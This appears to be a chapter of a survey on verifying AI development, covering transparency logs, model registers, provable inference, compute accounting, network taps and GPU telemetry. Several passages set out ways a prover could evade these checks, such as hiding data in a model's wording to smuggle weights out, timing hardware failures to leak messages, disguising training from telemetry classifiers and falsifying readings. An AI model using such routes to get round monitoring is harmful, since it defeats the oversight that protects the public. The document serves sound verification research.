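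The Atlas team built a prototype and used it to record the fine-tuning (further training) of two small language models. The design allows for dishonest cloud companies, model hubs and developers, but it assumes that whoever keeps the records is honest. Witnesses are meant to remove that assumption, so adding them would make Atlas stronger. Atlas also does not cover physical attacks on the protected hardware. An attested record can show that a program trained on a given dataset, but not whether that dataset contained poisoned examples.

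Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer publish a commitment to the list of items in its training data. The developer could later prove that a particular book was or wasn't on the list without revealing the rest. This could help settle a copyright dispute, but the proof concerns only the list. Proving that the developer trained the model on everything listed, and on nothing else, is much harder, and they knew of no practical way to do so privately for large models.

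### Government registers

A log can't reveal a model that nobody entered in it. Governments can instead legally require developers to register their models. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and requires the Commission to publish a list of them. A central register can hold confidential details, and the agency running it can correct mistakes and seek penalties for developers who don't register.

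If an agency keeps developers' filings in its own database, outsiders have to trust it not to lose or alter them. If a developer and the agency later disagree about what the developer disclosed before an accident, that database is evidence controlled by one of the parties. A public log would settle the dispute, although it can't compel anyone to file and is unsuitable for confidential information.

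Regulatory filings and transparency logs work well together. The developer would send the full filing to the agency and put its hash in a log that neither of them runs, so neither could later substitute another document undetected. The developer should add a long random number to the filing before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short filing, such as a single figure for computing power, by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The agency would still need inspectors and informants to find developers who ignored the law altogether.

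### Models behind a service

People who use a model through a company's service have no files to hash, so they can't use a hash to check whether the company has changed the model while keeping its name. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a solution in August 2026. Each version in service would carry a published hash as part of its name. The developer would run its safety evaluations in a trusted execution environment that records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation. A copy of the weights would go into escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, perhaps once public models were at least as capable in every risky area. After the release, anyone could check the original hash and evaluations against the actual model.

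The escrow makes the hash useful because a developer who published a false one would know that the release of the weights would expose it. That could take years, though, and the escrowed weights would be a target for thieves. The record of evaluations can also be incomplete. The hardware can attest to a complete transcript of one run, but a developer could run the tests ten times and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the developer would have to log each run before it started. Tang also suggests that cryptographic proofs could link a model's answers to its hash until the weights are released.

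In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a model's answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces the system and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact proof that a computation was done correctly that reveals nothing about the secret data used. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. The user checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

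The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Computing the commitment took about 39 minutes. After that, a single H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds. The proof for such a request was nearly 19 MB, and an ordinary processor needed 17 to 21 seconds to check it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

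Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is too much for every answer. A provider could instead prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to its GPU time. The sample would have to be drawn after the provider had sent its answers, because otherwise the provider could use the real model only for the answers it expected to prove.

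The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally serve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that FlashProve works on a version that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial systems use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different outputs in long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely, so an honest provider that serves the usual version might be unable to prove its own answer. The quantization problem also applies here. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival proof system, the FlashProve test used a third party's four-bit release of Maverick. The proofs tied answers to that copy, and linking it to Meta's original would require repeating the conversion.

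Song's alternative leaves the provider's normal software in place and checks random pieces of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction s of the pieces is bad, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is (1 − s)^k. By default, Song sets s at one half and makes 105 checks in each of three categories, which leaves almost no chance of missing a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for a whole answer. But a provider that cheats on just under half of every answer stays within the limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. The method is also at an earlier stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

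FlashProve's security argument is unusually thorough for a prototype, with machine-checked proofs that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code all match, and the program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in that program shouldn't make a false proof pass, since the user's checker would reject it, but it could leak information about the weights. Developers of closed models will probably want to audit the program before relying on it.

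A provider could still give one commitment to safety evaluators and another to customers, and produce valid proofs for both. A transparency log with witnesses would remedy this problem, called a split view, with little overhead. If evaluators and customers checked their proofs against the same logged commitment, they would know that the evaluators had tested the model customers were using. However, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, so a busy service would presumably have to log new commitments regularly and show that each contained the same weights.

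## Logging the use of computing power

A weights hash can identify a finished model, but it doesn't show how much computing power was used to train it or whether the same chips also trained a second model in secret. Some rules depend on this information. From October 2023 to January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A treaty between rival states might cap such runs or allow the largest only after safety tests. A record of computing would let an outsider check whether companies and states follow such rules. Researchers call the party whose computers are inspected the prover and the party inspecting them the verifier.

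Two detailed designs for such a record use plain hash commitments instead of a Merkle log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip store its hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), hashes of network traffic go straight to the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) mentions a Merkle root in a footnote, as part of a method for choosing which data a company must store. A transparency log could hold any of these hashes, and would be most useful when more than two parties rely on them. In a treaty with twenty members, for example, witnesses could assure all of them that they were seeing the same list.

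### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit's scheme relies on the fact that, during training, every chip holds part of the model's current weights in its memory.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip, copies its part of the weights to the prover's storage and records a hash of the copy. If the timing were predictable, the prover could load fake weights just before each snapshot.
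2. The prover keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, looks for tampering and reads the recorded hashes. The prover must match each one to a transcript.
4. The prover reveals the transcript inside a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs the training between them, which should give approximately the second checkpoint.
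5. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check the rule, for example by adding up the operations.

Shavit also calculated how many chips the verifier would have to inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10^25 operations. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of belonging to the run. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one snapshot in a 30-day period. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of catching the run, and the verifier needs 771 inspections over the year to have a 90% chance of catching it.

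| Operations in the run | H100 chips needed for one year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But as chips and algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model on fewer chips, so the verifier has to inspect more chips to catch a run.

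The scheme depends on a test that a forged transcript can't pass, and Shavit left open how to build one. A prover could, for instance, falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights from which training starts. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from the output of a known random-number generator, and having the prover commit to its data and settings before training. Committing to the data in advance is hard in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data during the run. There was also no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

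Shavit suggests that companies could publish hashes of their training transcripts now, without new hardware. A transparency log would stop them from quietly substituting other transcripts later. As Shavit acknowledges, this wouldn't prove that they hadn't trained other models too.

### Hashing a data centre's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device called a network tap on every data link between a data centre and the outside world, rather than relying on reports from the prover's own chips. The design is for data centres that serve models to customers.

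1. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header in which the prover could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of the light signal, so the prover can confirm that nothing else leaves.
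3. The prover stores the full contents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. The verifier learns whether the hashes match without seeing the contents.

Each side can observe what the other's equipment sends out, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplies. This matters between rival states because nobody has a dependable way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden functions.

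Storage would be affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes that each token is sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of wrapping, so more efficient packaging would sharply reduce the storage needed.

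In that worst case the verifier would receive 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year, or about 200 petabytes. A Merkle tree would avoid most of this data transfer. The device could build the tree as traffic passed, keeping about one hash per level, and send the verifier only the root at regular intervals. The verifier would then choose entries by position, and the prover would return each one with an inclusion proof of at most 53 hashes, or 1.7 kilobytes.

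Cankaya and colleagues had tested the design only in a software simulation when they published it in April 2026. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built equipment that cleans packet headers at that speed, and the hashing would fit on part of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

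The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It also can't block a hidden radio link or signals sent along the power cables. The prover could also hide data in the wording of the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it re-runs the model, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that amounts to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

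### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. The odds follow the same formula as for Song's random checks on a model's answers. If 1% of the recorded segments are false, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is

```
1 - 0.99^300 = 0.95
```

The length of the record makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work as well for a billion segments as for a hundred thousand. But, as with proofs of sampled answers, the verifier must choose which segments to check only after the prover has committed to the record. The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false segment. If false segments pass half the time, the chance of detection drops to 78%.

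Falsifying 1% of the record for 100,000 H100s could still hide 3 × 10^25 operations a year at the chips' peak speed, three times the run in Shavit's example. The verifier would need about 3,000 checks to have the same 95% chance of detecting falsification of 0.1% of the record.

### Computing that nobody recorded

Neither a Merkle tree nor any number of checks can reveal a segment that the prover never recorded. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into secret work in data centres that the verifier knows about and work in data centres that it doesn't.

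For known data centres they propose compute accounting, which compares the total use of the chips with the work that the prover has declared. Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

```
hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)
```

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the prover declares a training run of 10^25 operations. The chip-hours this run needs depend on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. At 50%, which is common in training, the run would account for 5.6 million chip-hours and leave 23% of the total unexplained. At 40%, it would account for 6.9 million, nearly all of the total. The unexplained 23% could therefore come from secret training or from inefficient code.

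Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the uncertainty by modelling the best achievable utilisation, or by comparing power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. If chips had secure firmware, each could also keep a protected count of the records it had signed, so the verifier would notice a missing record. Even so, they consider monitoring from outside the chip suitable only where a small fraction of undeclared computing is acceptable.

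Finding hidden data centres mostly means tracking chips and people. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They would have few factories to monitor, since Shavit counted fewer than two dozen able to make suitable chips in 2023. Satellite images and suppliers' records could help, although a state might avoid satellites by building underground. Many people would also have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

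Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, and a prover that cheated would have to evade all six at once. In 2025 they thought a prover could probably circumvent the first three, which are technical, until research advanced substantially. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

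### False readings

A transparency log preserves false readings as well as true ones, including false GPU telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier used only these measurements and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy when nobody was trying to deceive it. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training.

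They then disguised training in 20 ways, such as mixing it with inference (running a finished model) or making it look like cryptocurrency mining. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguises have a physical limit because training requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass and so uses extra energy.

All these tests used genuine measurements. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't switch off the counters, change their values or feed in invented ones, and they say that preventing this requires special hardware. Without that hardware, whoever runs the machine controls the counters. The method therefore suits a cloud company monitoring its customers, who can disguise their work but can't alter the host's readings. It is much weaker against the cloud company itself, which could report that its chips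 were idle during a training run and get a valid inclusion proof for the false entry.

Logging still has some value here, because the operator has to commit to its readings before it knows what other evidence will turn up. If a power meter or a whistleblower later contradicts them, the operator can't revise the entries to fit. Shavit sees a similar advantage for training transcripts. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so a prover who forges a transcript must commit to it without knowing every test it will have to pass.

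### What the entries give away

Companies and states will object that such records expose their secrets. Hash commitments largely address this concern, but a verifier could still guess short contents, as with regulatory filings. If each packet held a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

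The timing and number of entries can also leak information. A steady rise in hashes would reveal growing demand for a company's models, and a burst of weight snapshots could reveal the start of a training run. An ordinary transparency log would expose these patterns to everyone, because each signed tree head includes the number of entries. The prover could instead submit one entry a day containing the root of a private tree, and pad that tree to a constant size with dummy records. But monitors would then have less to examine, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that the dummy records weren't hiding real work.

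### Repeating a calculation exactly

Re-running is a strong test only if an honest prover's work can be reproduced. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs split sums among thousands of parallel units, and engineers long treated the resulting differences as unavoidable noise. Shavit expected two repetitions of the same training run to diverge for this reason.

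For inference, much of this noise is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models with standard, unmodified software and got bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software and the batch size stayed the same, even on different cards of the same type. The batch size is the number of requests that the chip processes together. The exception was code using atomic additions, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in some code for models with compressed, whole-number weights. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs matched, but changing the batch size or hardware could alter the output.

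The prover would therefore need to log its software and hardware, plus one number for each pass through the model. An earlier method that forced identical results at every batch size slowed the system by about 20%. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need the same hardware. But one expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing, which would limit this approach to small samples.

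Exact re-running would close most of the 40-megabit channel in the network-tap design, because the prover could no longer pass off altered answers as rounding noise. It wouldn't expose every hidden request, though. Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results when a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an unreported request in the same batch could leave the other answers unchanged.

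Cankaya tested inference, but most proposed limits concern training. Training can be repeated exactly on some systems, since Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to Baker and colleagues. On other systems, the verifier would have to accept approximate matches, which could let forgeries pass.

### Faults and cheating

Even with exact re-running, a mismatch can come from a faulty chip or an unrecorded software update rather than from cheating. A hash can't show which of these caused it, because one wrong bit changes the hash as completely as a different calculation would. The verifier needs the underlying data to see how large the difference is and whether it recurs. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, so a prover could not plausibly blame such errors for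 repeated mismatches.

Hardware failures that interrupt an answer are much more common, so a cheating prover could hide a signal in them more easily. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience in training Llama 3 that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. A prover could send out about one kilobit a day by choosing when each failure happened, which is too little for a model but enough for a short message. The verifier could look for unusual failure rates in the traffic that the device had already hashed.

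Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the case and demand more intrusive checks. It would call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose partial penalties only after these steps. Before the first mismatch occurs, the parties should agree on these stages and on how many failures a prover may report before an investigation begins.
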